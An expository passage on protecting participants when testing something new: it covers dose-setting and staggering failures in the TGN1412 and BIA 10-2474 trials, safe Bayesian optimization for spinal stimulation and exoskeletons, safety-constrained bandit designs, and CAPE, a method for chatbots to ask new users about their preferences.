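
The designs described so far use results from people who have already taken the drug. A first-in-human trial starts without any, so researchers have to choose the first dose from animal and laboratory results. In non-cancer trials, the participants are often healthy volunteers, who take the risk without any prospect of treatment. Serious harm in these trials is rare, but in London in 2006, all six men who received an antibody called TGN1412 needed intensive care, and in Rennes in 2016, a drug called BIA 10-2474 killed one volunteer and made four others ill.

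### Choosing the first dose of TGN1412

TGN1412 attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. These cells normally also need a signal through the T-cell receptor to become active, but TGN1412 activated them without it. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. In rodents, similar antibodies had mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

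TeGenero derived its first human dose from monkeys. Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a talk given after the trial, reconstructs the steps:

- The monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) without observable harm.
- Converting this to a human equivalent gave 16 mg/kg.
- Dividing by a standard safety factor of ten gave 1.6 mg/kg.
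- TeGenero went lower still, to 0.1 mg/kg, which is 500 times less than the monkeys had tolerated.

That margin looks generous, but it is only informative if the drug does roughly the same thing in monkeys as in people. Sims also estimates how strongly 0.1 mg/kg would act on human cells. A 70-kilogram man would receive 7 milligrams, which in 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar. Half the receptors are occupied at 1.88 nanomolar, so the share occupied at the first dose is about

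18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88) = 91 percent.

TGN1412 activated its receptor, so the first dose, 0.1 mg/kg, was probably close to producing the strongest effect the drug could have. The same starting dose might be reasonable for a drug that blocks a receptor. At 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose given, the share of receptors occupied falls below 10 percent.

Sims recommends also calculating the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people. The receptor calculation puts it at about 0.001 mg/kg for TGN1412. A laboratory experiment gives about 0.003, based on the lowest concentration at which the mouse antibody that TGN1412 came from made human T cells multiply. The men therefore received roughly 30 to 100 times the MABEL. This is partly hindsight, and nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength, but researchers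 had published the cell experiment in 2003. (Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, states that TeGenero used the MABEL approach to set its dose, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

Starting at the MABEL does not make the rest of a trial safe. As Sims points out, escalation eventually has to reach doses at which the drug acts. One of her suggestions for that stage is to give 10 percent of a dose on the first day, 30 percent on the second and 60 percent on the third.

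### Why the monkeys tolerated it

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of the CD28 receptor in 25 monkeys was identical to the human one, contrary to an early suspicion that the monkey form was slightly different. TGN1412 also attached to monkey and human T cells about equally well, yet the monkey cells showed no calcium response, a sign of activation.

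The difference seems to lie in which cells carry the receptor CD28. Human effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to threats the body has met before, carry it, and TGN1412 activated them strongly. The corresponding monkey cells lack it, which nobody knew in 2006, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. This may not be the full explanation, since *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, suggests that scientists have underestimated the role of the antibody's stem, the Fc region, which attaches to other immune cells.

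Most T cells carry CD28, so it was surprising that the drug should favour the regulatory ones, and this gave TeGenero at least one reason to investigate further. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to explore this properly may be the root cause of the disaster.

### Six infusions in an hour

Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, tested TGN1412 on 13 March 2006 in a unit it leased at Northwick Park Hospital. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo. The infusions started ten minutes apart, beginning at 8 a.m., and by about 9 a.m. all six men had the drug in their blood. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the hospital doctors who later took over the men's care, describe what followed in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal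 Antibody*.

| Time after each man's infusion | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 to 95 minutes | Five men developed severe headaches and all six had back pain |
| About 4 hours | Blood pressure had dropped in all six |
| 4 to 6½ hours | Temperatures reached 39.5 to 40°C |
| 5 hours | One man showed signs of respiratory failure |
| 5½ hours | Parexel's unit gave the first steroids |
| 8 hours | The typical count of lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells that includes T cells, was down 97 percent |
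| 12 hours | One man went onto a ventilator and into intensive care |
| 16 hours | The other five followed him into intensive care |

The men had a cytokine storm, in which activated immune cells release large amounts of the molecules that drive inflammation. All six needed dialysis, and two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. All survived, some with permanent injuries. Under the protocol, an outside laboratory analysed the eight-hour blood samples, so the results were not available while the men were getting worse.

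All six men reacted within about 90 minutes. If Parexel had waited two hours after the first man's infusion, it would almost certainly have spared the other five. Attarwala writes that the first man already had symptoms when the last was due for his infusion. This is barely possible given the recorded times, since the earliest headache began 50 minutes after an infusion, which for the first man would have been 8.50. But with ten-minute gaps, the staff had little chance of learning anything from one man before treating the next. The volunteers' information sheet said that Parexel would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

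According to the Royal Statistical Society, TeGenero's application mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm, but the medical assessor at the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, did not question the interval between infusions or the plans for treating such a reaction. The ethics committee asked about the volunteers' pay and about screening for tuberculosis and HIV, and requested an immunologist's opinion. Only one of the three replies addressed the trial's design. It was written on TeGenero's own notepaper, and its writer considered the risk low. Low risk may have been a reason to run the trial, but it was a poor reason to treat six men within an hour, because waiting longer between infusions would have had little downside.

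### From 0.25 to 100 milligrams in Rennes

The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474, a capsule, at first for nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. The French company Biotrial ran the trial. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, lists the doses in its *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016).

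| Part of the trial | Doses (mg) | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| One dose per volunteer | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 100 | July to October 2015 |
| One dose a day for ten days | 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 50 | October 2015 to January 2016 |

Eight new volunteers joined at each step, six on the drug and two on a placebo. Only the first group had sentinel dosing, in which researchers treat one or two people and wait before treating the rest. In that group, one volunteer took the drug and another the placebo a day before the other six. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, the statisticians Bird, Bailey and colleagues compare the protocol with what Biotrial did and list the interval between volunteers as ten minutes, the same as in London.

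The starting dose was cautious. The independent scientific committee that ANSM convened to investigate the accident put it at about 1/400 of the highest dose that had seemed harmless in animals (*Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee*, 2016). The volunteers' results then showed that the drug was stronger in people than the animal tests had suggested. Researchers had expected to need 10 to 40 mg to block FAAH completely, but 0.25 mg blocked about half of it in the volunteers and 5 mg blocked nearly all.

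Raising the dose above 5 mg could do little more to FAAH but could still affect other enzymes. The planned maximum of 100 mg had been reasonable given the animal data, but it was now about 20 times a fully effective dose, which the committee called "absolutely excessive". Bial and Biotrial did not lower the maximum. According to Bird and colleagues, the protocol even allowed single doses of up to 505 mg.

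### The step from 20 to 50 milligrams

The repeated doses had doubled at each step until Biotrial went from 20 to 50 mg, two and a half times as much. ANSM's committee thought it was common sense to take smaller steps near the top of the range. The protocol did not rule out the larger step, because it did not specify any of the repeated doses. ANSM had approved both parts of the trial together, before anyone had taken a dose. Bird and colleagues argue that if the second part had needed a separate application, Bial would have had to present the first part's results.

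Fifty milligrams a day may have looked safe because six people had taken 100 mg at once without serious harm. But with daily doses, part of each dose is still in the body when the next one arrives. If the body clears half of the drug every *h* hours, the peak level eventually rises to

1 / (1 − 2^(−24/*h*))

times the peak after one dose. The half-life *h* was about 10 hours in the volunteers who took 100 mg once. That gives a multiplier of 1.23, so 50 mg a day would build up to the level of a single dose of about 62 mg. With a half-life of 24 hours the multiplier is 2, and the level matches the highest single dose that anyone had taken. With 48 hours it is 3.4, equivalent to a single dose of 171 mg. Bird and colleagues accordingly consider the 50 mg regimen hard to justify unless the half-life was known to be a day or less.

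The drug's half-life was evidently longer than 10 hours. With a 10-hour half-life, the drug level would have stopped rising noticeably by the third day, but in some of the volunteers on 50 mg it was still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth doses. ANSM's committee thought the body had probably reached the limit of how fast it could remove the drug, and saw weaker signs of this in the 20 mg group. Biotrial did not have the 20 mg results when it chose the next dose, because its schedule relied on drug levels from two groups earlier. Its newest figures came from volunteers on 10 mg. The 20 mg group had finished 19 days before the 50 mg group began, and a longer pause would have let Biotrial see the problem.

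Doubling the dose from 20 mg to 40 mg, instead of raising it to 50 mg, would probably not have been much safer. The committee linked the injuries to the total amount each volunteer had taken. Volunteers on 20 mg a day had taken 200 mg by the end without serious harm, and the first volunteer on 50 mg a day fell ill after taking 250 mg. At 40 mg a day, a volunteer would pass 250 mg on the seventh of the ten days. The total is only a rough guide, since the body clears some of the drug along the way. Lowering the maximum dose once 5 mg had proved fully effective would have done more good than a smaller final step.

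### The morning of 11 January

On Sunday 10 January 2016, the fifth day at 50 mg, one volunteer developed double vision, a headache and other neurological symptoms, and went to hospital that evening. At about eight the next morning, before the results of his brain scan had come back, the other seven members of his group took their sixth dose. Five of them were taking the real drug. Later that morning the first volunteer was in a coma, and Bial and Biotrial stopped the trial. He died on 17 January. Four of the other five volunteers on the drug also developed symptoms, and two still had problems with coordination or memory when they left hospital. Biotrial told ANSM on 14 January, three days after stopping the trial.

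Because Biotrial gave the sixth dose, ANSM's committee inferred that the company had not initially thought the drug could be responsible for the volunteer's illness. But Bird and colleagues cite a French press report that Biotrial's duty doctor had raised that question when referring the volunteer to hospital. Uncertainty about the cause was itself a reason to withhold the morning's capsules until the scan results arrived.

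The other volunteers had agreed to take part before anyone in the trial fell seriously ill. Neither the committee's report nor ANSM's chronology shows that Biotrial told them that morning about the hospitalisation or asked whether they still wanted to continue.

It is unclear how much harm the sixth dose did. Before that dose, the five volunteers had already taken the same 250 mg as the man who died, and one of them reportedly had symptoms on the Sunday. Stopping at the first serious illness can be too late to protect the other participants. In a 1993 trial of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, doctors stopped treatment after one patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week. Attarwala reports that seven others later developed severe liver damage, and five of them died.

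### Stopping rules that allowed four severe reactions

According to Bird and colleagues, the Rennes protocol advised against a higher dose if four or more volunteers in a group had the same kind of severe drug-related event, so one severe reaction would not have required Biotrial to halt escalation. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings, the threshold was six volunteers, which was everyone in the group taking the drug. The protocol presented even these limits as guidelines.

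The stopping rules were loose. If a dose severely harmed half the people who took it, the chance that at least four out of six would be affected is 22/64, or 34 percent, so a rule that stopped only at four would let the dose rise about two times in three. The 3+3 design, meant for patients with advanced cancer, would raise the dose about one time in six.

A safety committee had to approve each dose increase, so its judgement could have made up for weak rules. Its members came from Bial and Biotrial, as Phase I rules allow. When two volunteers taking 10 mg had two episodes of disturbed vision each, the committee decided that the drug was not the cause. The protocol also let Biotrial split a group and wait 24 hours if there were safety concerns, but Biotrial never did.

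In London, a sentinel dosed two hours ahead would have been enough, but at 50 mg the sentinel would have needed a much longer lead. A day after the first capsule, the sentinel would have shown no sign of harm. If the sentinel had stayed one day ahead throughout, the others would each have taken four doses, or 200 mg, by the time the sentinel fell ill. Stopping then might have spared them, but waiting for the sentinel to finish all ten days would have protected them much better.

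### Whether the drug or the design was to blame

After the London trial, the MHRA found that Parexel had followed the protocol and given the correct dose of an uncontaminated drug. It attributed the injuries to an unexpected effect of the drug. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* noted that the regulator had not addressed whether Parexel should have treated one man at a time. Some claimed that nobody could have foreseen the reaction. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that a more cautious design could have kept most of the men from harm even if the cause had been sabotage, which the police had considered. Waiting between volunteers can protect the later ones even when nobody has predicted what will go wrong.

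For the Rennes trial, *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes a possible threshold effect that the data available at the time did not predict. ANSM's committee partly agreed. It examined studies in four animal species and found nothing that should have kept the drug from being tested in people. It also warned that after an accident, investigators can nearly always find matching damage in animals given enormous doses. A 2026 review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, gives more weight to the animals' symptoms, which included poor coordination and weakness even at doses below the toxic range.

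The most likely cause was the drug's action on something other than FAAH. *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions* reports that later research found BIA 10-2474 affected several targets that similar drugs did not. Bial could have discovered some of this beforehand. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes, and ANSM's committee noted that Bial had tested the drug on only three others in that family. BIA 10-2474 was at most 100 times more active against FAAH than against other enzymes, compared with about 14,000 times for a Pfizer drug of the same type.

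Broader testing might still not have predicted brain damage. The stronger objection to the trial's design is the choice of dose, because results from Biotrial's own volunteers had shown that 50 mg was about ten times the dose needed for the drug's intended effect. The committee found that the trial complied with the regulations, and considered this a sign of a dangerous "supremacy of rules over common sense and scientific logic".

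### European guidance after each trial

CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that, after the London trial, a British government expert group recommended giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to appear. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline with similar advice in 2007. According to Bird and colleagues, consultation had weakened it. Under the draft, researchers testing high-risk drugs were to treat people one after another within each group. Under the final text, it was "usually" appropriate to treat one person first, and researchers could still treat several together if they justified it. The EMA also said its guidelines were not binding. BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk under this guideline, so Bial could base its doses on the animal toxicity results without calculating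 a MABEL.

The EMA's revised guideline, adopted in July 2017 and effective from February 2018, also covers trials that combine several parts, as the Rennes trial did, according to ECRIN's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human*. EMA's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* lists the topics covered, including the starting dose, later dose steps, the maximum dose, stopping rules and the review of results as they come in. The November 2016 draft had called for one person to be treated first in every group, not only the first. It also asked researchers to review all relevant data from one group before treating the next, with some exceptions for missing drug levels. EMA's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* still lists the 2017 revision as the current version.

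Bird and colleagues considered the draft an improvement but still too lenient. They wanted regulators to be able to strike off companies that weaken the precautions in an approved protocol. They also doubted that one sentinel is enough when people differ widely in sensitivity to a drug. If a dose harms one person in three, a single sentinel escapes harm 67 percent of the time. With three sentinels, treated a day or more apart, all of them escape harm only 30 percent of the time.

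## Trying settings on the body in spinal stimulation and exoskeletons

Sentinel dosing protects later volunteers by having someone else go first. This does not work for a device that must suit one particular body, because its user has to try every setting themselves. For example, some patients with spinal cord injuries have electrodes implanted next to the cord. The right pattern of current can help a patient grip, but a bad one can be painful and set back rehabilitation. Asking patients beforehand helps little, since they cannot know how a pattern will feel until they try it.

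### How SafeOpt widens the safe range

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for searches of this kind. It tries one setting at a time and receives a noisy score, such as a comfort rating. It aims to find the best setting without ever trying an unsafe one, meaning one whose true score is below a threshold *h*.

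1. The researchers supply at least one setting that they know is safe.
2. They also supply a number *L*, which limits how fast the score can change. If two settings are a distance *d* apart, their scores differ by at most *L* × *d*.
3. After each trial, a Gaussian process (the statistical method used in SAFE-T) gives every setting an estimated score μ and a standard deviation σ. The true score should lie between μ − βσ and μ + βσ, where β sets the width of the margin.
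4. A new setting counts as safe if, for some setting already in the safe set, the lower bound minus *L* × *d* is at least *h*.
5. The next trial uses the most uncertain setting among those that could be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set.

Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10, the threshold is 4, *L* is 1.5 points per milliamp, and 2 milliamps is known to be safe. After a few trials, the lower bound on comfort at 2 milliamps is 7. Comfort would have to fall by 3 points to reach the threshold, which takes at least 3 / 1.5 = 2 milliamps, so the algorithm may go up to 4 milliamps. If the lower bound there is 5.5, the safe range extends to 5 milliamps. If the lower bound at 5 milliamps is 4.6, the range extends only to 5.4. The steps shrink as the patient's comfort approaches the threshold, whereas a cancer trial usually fixes its shrinking steps in advance.

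Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on stored film ratings. For one user, it started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given the top rating, and moved on to *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. The user had rated them all above the threshold. An algorithm without a safety rule tried more varied films, and the user had rated its fourth suggestion, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, below the threshold.

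### What the guarantee needs

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

*f*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *h* for every trial *t*,

where *f*(*x*ₜ) is the true score of the setting in trial *t*. This covers the whole run. With δ at 0.05, the chance of even one unsafe trial is at most 5 percent, however long the search lasts. Escalation with overdose control, at its usual starting cap, allows a 25 percent chance of an overdose for each patient. SafeOpt also finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach, but it will miss a better one that lies beyond a band of unsafe settings.

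The guarantee fails if *L* is too low. Suppose the patient's comfort drops by 3 points per milliamp above 2 milliamps. With *L* set to 1.5, SafeOpt would still class 4 milliamps as safe, and the patient would receive a setting whose true score is 1 or 2. Setting *L* too high is safe but can end the search. At 6 points per milliamp, the safe range would grow by only half a milliamp, so a device that adjusts in whole milliamps would never leave its starting point.

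SafeOpt also needs a safe setting to begin, because it evaluates each new setting by its distance from one already in the safe set. If that first setting is unsafe, the first trial can cause the harm that the guarantee was meant to prevent. TeGenero likewise believed its starting dose of TGN1412 was safe, but it seriously harmed the volunteers who received it.

The margin β causes a less obvious problem. The 2015 proof uses

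β² = 2*B* + 300 γₜ log³(*t*/δ),

where *B* limits how rough the score function can be overall, and γₜ measures how much *t* trials could reveal about it. At the tenth trial, with δ at 0.05 and γₜ at only 1, β is more than 200 standard deviations. So wide a margin would make the search extremely slow, and programmers have generally replaced it with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

The proof no longer holds with that shortcut. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports 10,000 simulated runs of SafeOpt with β set to 2, of which 2,862 tried at least one unsafe setting. The value of *L* was correct, so the narrow margin caused these failures. The test was demanding because the threshold was only slightly below the function's average, which made many settings unsafe. All the runs also used the same function. But someone using SafeOpt on a patient could not know beforehand whether their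 case was easier.

Later proofs give a much smaller β, but it still depends on *B*. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive *B* from what they know about a system, and report that a wrong value led to significant safety violations. Their alternative bases safety only on *L* and a limit on the measurement noise. For a machine, *L* can come from physics or a detailed simulation. It is harder to see where *L* would come from for a patient's comfort, because measuring it means trying different settings, which would already have to be safe.

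Other researchers estimate *B* during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a safety proof for an algorithm that does so. Researchers then no longer have to guess *B*, but the early data still come from settings near the safe start. Those data may be misleading about settings further out, as the early results were in the trial that went from 10 to 25 milligrams.

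### Spinal stimulation in rats and patients

In the first spinal test of SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues used data recorded from rats with spinal injuries, covering 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored much of the range it could safely reach, while an algorithm without a safety rule soon chose settings that fell below the safety threshold. The score was muscle activity, so "unsafe" meant a weak response. Painful patterns often produce weak responses, according to the paper, but the data did not measure pain directly.

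*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) describes the next test, which involved a patient. Its algorithm, StageOpt, first maps out the safe settings and then looks for the best one among them. This is useful when safety and benefit need different measurements. In the first stage, for instance, the researchers could ask the patient only about comfort. The patient, who was tetraplegic (paralysed in all four limbs), completed 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode based on comparisons of how well they worked, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern.

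StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns in 564 trials. The physicians were confident that it had found all the safe ones after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 it was doing better than their own best choice. This is encouraging, but the results come from one patient. Even if each trial had carried an independent 0.5 percent chance of an unsafe pattern, there would have been about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in 564 trials.

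StageOpt also assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern never changes, although ten weeks of rehabilitation is meant to change it. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this. If they scored the physicians' choice early on, the patient's recovery could explain some of StageOpt's later advantage. It would be worse if a patient became more sensitive, because a pattern classed as safe in week two could hurt in week eight, and StageOpt never removes a pattern from its safe set.

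*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) reports another test on one patient, with a hospital review board's approval and therapists supervising. Therapists first ran 132 trials with settings typical of ordinary treatment, which gave the algorithm its initial data and a safe place to start. It then chose 441 of the next 504 settings, and the therapists chose the rest. The researchers limited the algorithm to electrode arrangements consistent with clinical experience. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds.

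The patient relaxed in a wheelchair while sensors recorded muscle activity. The score rose when the target muscle responded strongly and the others did not. The algorithm therefore learned about the patient's body rather than their preferences. This made the measurement more objective, but it left out anything the patient minded that the sensors could not detect.

### Ratings and comparisons of exoskeleton gaits

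Lower-body exoskeletons are motorised frames that can walk for people with paralysis. Engineers can generate many stable gaits, but users find different ones comfortable. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) set out to learn each user's opinion of the whole range of gaits, not just the best one. They consider methods like SafeOpt too cautious for this purpose, because a user can tolerate an occasional bad gait.

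After each gait, the user rates it "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and may also say whether it was better than the previous one. "Very bad" means that the gait felt unsafe, or so uncomfortable that the user never wants to repeat it. A comparison gives the algorithm at most one bit of information, and a rating on this scale gives up to two. From these answers the algorithm estimates a score μ for each gait, with a standard deviation σ. It considers a gait only if

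μ + λσ > *b*,

where *b* is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad".

With a negative λ, the algorithm requires a better estimate for an uncertain gait before trying it, as in SafeOpt, while a positive λ lets it accept a worse one. The human experiment used a λ of 0.45, which allows any gait with up to a 67 percent probability of being "very bad" under the model. Matching a 25 percent cap would require a λ of about −0.67.

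Among the gaits that pass, the algorithm picks the one whose rating and comparison should provide the most information. It looks for gaits where it cannot predict the user's answer but the user would answer consistently. If two gaits feel the same to the user, the answer to a comparison between them would be mostly noise.

Three people without disabilities tested the method on an exoskeleton called Atalante. The researchers varied step length, step duration and two angles of the pelvis, which gave 1,750 possible gaits. Each person tried 40. The first was picked at random, without a known safe starting point, from gaits that engineers had designed to be stable. The algorithm learned from the first 30 trials. The last ten tested how well it predicted the person's ratings, and they excluded any gait it predicted would be "very bad".

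Most of the algorithm's predictions were within one category of the actual rating. This is a weak test, since always predicting "neutral" would be within one category for every gait the user did not call "very bad". All three users strongly disliked gaits with the smallest pelvic angles, but they disagreed about step length and duration, which an average over users would have hidden.

Li and colleagues report that the ratings were noisy and may have depended on the user's experience and the order of the gaits. They also note that firm conclusions about users' preferences would require tests on people with paralysis. Their simulations suggest that a more cautious rule might have reduced accuracy only slightly. With λ at −0.45, the algorithm tried fewer "very bad" gaits than with higher values, and it predicted preferences among the acceptable gaits about as well as with no restriction.

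### Dose-finding as a bandit problem

SafeOpt is a method for bandit problems, which involve repeated choices between uncertain options. They are named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. A gambler has to divide their plays between the machine that looks best so far and others that might be better. The aim is usually the highest average payout. Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, adapt this to Phase I trials by looking instead for the dose whose toxicity is nearest the target.

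They use Thompson sampling. For each dose, the computer draws a random toxicity rate from the posterior, and the next patient receives the dose whose draw is nearest the target. Some patients therefore receive a dose that might be the MTD even when another looks better. This keeps the trial from settling on a dose too early, as the CRM can.

For the simplest version, Aziz and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients on a wrong dose grows only with the logarithm of the trial's size. Nearly everyone in a very large trial would therefore receive the MTD, but Phase I trials are small. If the MTD has the target toxicity rate of 30 percent and another dose has a rate of 50 percent, the main term in their limit is log(*n*) / 0.087. For a trial of 36 patients this is 41, so the theorem does not rule out giving all of them the more toxic dose.

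The simplest version also starts by treating all doses alike, so the first patient is as likely to receive the highest dose as the lowest. More elaborate versions, which assume that toxicity rises with dose, typically did better than established designs in simulations. But Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) point out in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* that this way of posing the problem does not penalize testing a toxic dose.

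Wang and colleagues study the harder task of finding the best of several drugs while keeping every dose safe with high probability. Their algorithm repeatedly tests each drug at the highest dose it can show to be safe, then uses the results to raise that dose. It requires a known safe starting dose for every drug. Its more general version also requires that harm always rises with dose, and no faster than a known rate. SafeOpt has much the same conditions, but doesn't require harm to rise with dose.

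### Average harm and each person's harm

A trial can meet a limit on average harm while treating some of its patients very badly. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) gives a clear example, in which one treatment works half the time and never causes harm, while another always works but always causes harm. If the average rate of harm may not exceed 30 percent, the best plan for 100 patients is to give 30 of them the harmful treatment, which is certain to injure them.

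SEEDA, the 2020 design that *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* introduced, uses a limit of this kind. It tries to treat as many patients effectively as possible, subject to

P(average toxicity across all patients ≤ target) ≥ 1 − δ.

It begins by giving every dose once, so one early patient takes the highest dose regardless of the results at lower doses. After that, it keeps a dose available while its toxicity is uncertain and drops it only when the results suggest it is too toxic. The expected number of patients on overly toxic doses stays below a fixed limit however large the trial becomes. But that limit is higher when some dose has a risk close to the target, and the patients counted within it get no individual protection.

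Chen and colleagues instead count a penalty for every patient, equal to the benefit the patient missed or the amount by which the treatment's risk exceeded the limit, whichever is larger. In their example, each use of the harmful treatment adds a penalty of 0.7, which its success cannot offset. A good algorithm will therefore use that treatment only rarely, but it is still allowed to. Their algorithms also judge uncertain treatments optimistically, so some patients have to be harmed before the algorithms drop a treatment.

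Even a strict limit on each treatment's risk usually applies to its average effect. SafeOpt's guarantee likewise covers a setting's true score, so a patient can still react badly to a setting that is fine on average. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) address this in *Safety by Design* by limiting the harm that actually occurs, which they call the realized cost. In each round, the chance that this cost exceeds a threshold τ must be at most δ.

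In their model, a higher dose increases both the average harm and its unpredictability. If *g* is the dose's strength from 0 to 1, *c* is this patient's average harm at full strength and κ measures the random variation, a dose is acceptable when

*g* × (*c* + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

Because *c* depends on the patient's characteristics, someone with poor kidney function can get a lower limit than another patient. Suppose *c* is 4, κ is 2, τ is 5 and δ is 5 percent, and the random variation follows a bell curve.

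| Rule | Highest dose allowed | Average harm | Chance that harm exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average harm | 100% | 4.0 | 31% |
| Limit on realized harm | 56% | 2.2 | 0.7% |

The second rule is stricter than its 5 percent target because it has to work for other patterns of variation too. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments on synthetic and real data, the rule led to substantially fewer violations than limits on average harm did.

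The method can start from a dose of zero, which causes no harm in the model, so it does not need a known safe starting dose. But researchers learn nothing from a zero dose, and to start higher they must know an upper limit for *c*. If they know only that *c* is at most 10, the first dose can be about a third of full strength. They must also know in advance how harm scales with dose, and assume that it scales the same way for everyone. The method also requires very large harms to be at least as rare as under a bell curve, so it does not cover a drug that is harmless to most people but devastating to a few for reasons the patient data do not show.

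The 5 percent also applies to each round separately, so the rule would permit about five breaches over 100 rounds, whereas SafeOpt's 5 percent covers the entire search. Limiting the risk to 5 percent across all 100 rounds would mean lowering δ to 0.05 percent per round. In the example, that reduces the highest dose from 56 to 42 percent of full strength, a fairly modest reduction for making even one breach unlikely.

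## Asking new users what they want from a language-model assistant

Unlike doctors testing a drug, an assistant can learn a lot by asking before it acts. Researchers have developed several ways to choose the questions, mostly to help chatbots tailor their replies to people they know nothing about.

### Finding the most informative question

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a method for asking users about their unstated preferences before answering them. In the paper's example, two people ask a chatbot how to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and the other is a patient who wants simple instructions, but neither mentions this.

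CAPE treats the user's preferences as a hidden state, a profile of the features they care about in a reply, such as tone, technical terms or worked examples, and how much of each they want. Each answer the user gives reveals one entry in the profile. In the experiments, CAPE could ask five questions about 15 possible features, but users cared about only two to four on average, so many questions would be about features that didn't matter to them.

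To get more out of each answer, CAPE learns beforehand, from many complete profiles, which preferences tend to go together. One version of the method sorts users into types and chooses the question with the highest information gain, which is

H(type) − expected H(type after the answer).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the type is certain.

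Suppose half of all users are casual and half are formal. Nine in ten casual users want a conversational tone, but only one in ten formal users do. After either answer to a question about tone, the assistant would be 90 percent sure of the user's type, so the entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. Suppose also that half of each type want diagrams. The assistant can't predict how a user would answer a question about diagrams, but it would learn nothing about the user's type from the answer, so the gain is zero.

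The answer about tone also changes the predictions for features that the assistant never asks about. If 80 percent of casual users and 20 percent of formal users like jokes, a "yes" to a conversational tone raises the chance that this user likes jokes from 50 percent to

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent.

### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on problems in medicine, mathematics, common sense and social reasoning, with 100 problems per subject and 50 users per problem. A language model played each invented user, such as a Polish maker of stringed instruments, and gave short answers with no extra information. A second model, GPT-4.1, wrote a reply based on the predicted profile and graded how well it matched the user's true profile. A score of 0 means the reply was no better than a generic one, and 100 means it was as good as one written from the whole profile.

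| Method | Questions asked | Average score over the four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |
| Assuming the average user's preferences | 0 | 75.5 |
| Language model trained by trial and error to ask useful questions | 5 | 68.5 |
| Language model trained for conversation in general | 5 | 22.9 |
| Language model simply told to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise CAPE's lead over the model trained by trial and error, 80.8 against 68.5. The second row gives a harder test, the comparison with asking nothing. Five well-chosen questions gained only about five points over that baseline, and the trained model's five questions left users worse off than if it had assumed they were average. In one medical problem, that model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions.

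The choice of question mattered surprisingly little. In all four subjects, picking questions at random scored within 0.01 of the best rule on a five-point scale, and the researchers selected information gain for only one of them. Choosing questions well saved each user about one question. Most of CAPE's advantage came from predicting the preferences it had not asked about.

CAPE is designed to maximise the match between reply and profile. Each feature the user cares about gets a grade from 0 to 5, and the score is the weighted average. The score has no term for harm. A reply that gets 5 on features with 80 percent of the weight and 0 on the rest still scores 4 out of 5, even if the neglected feature was a frightened patient's need for reassurance. Thall's average toxicity burden has the same weakness.

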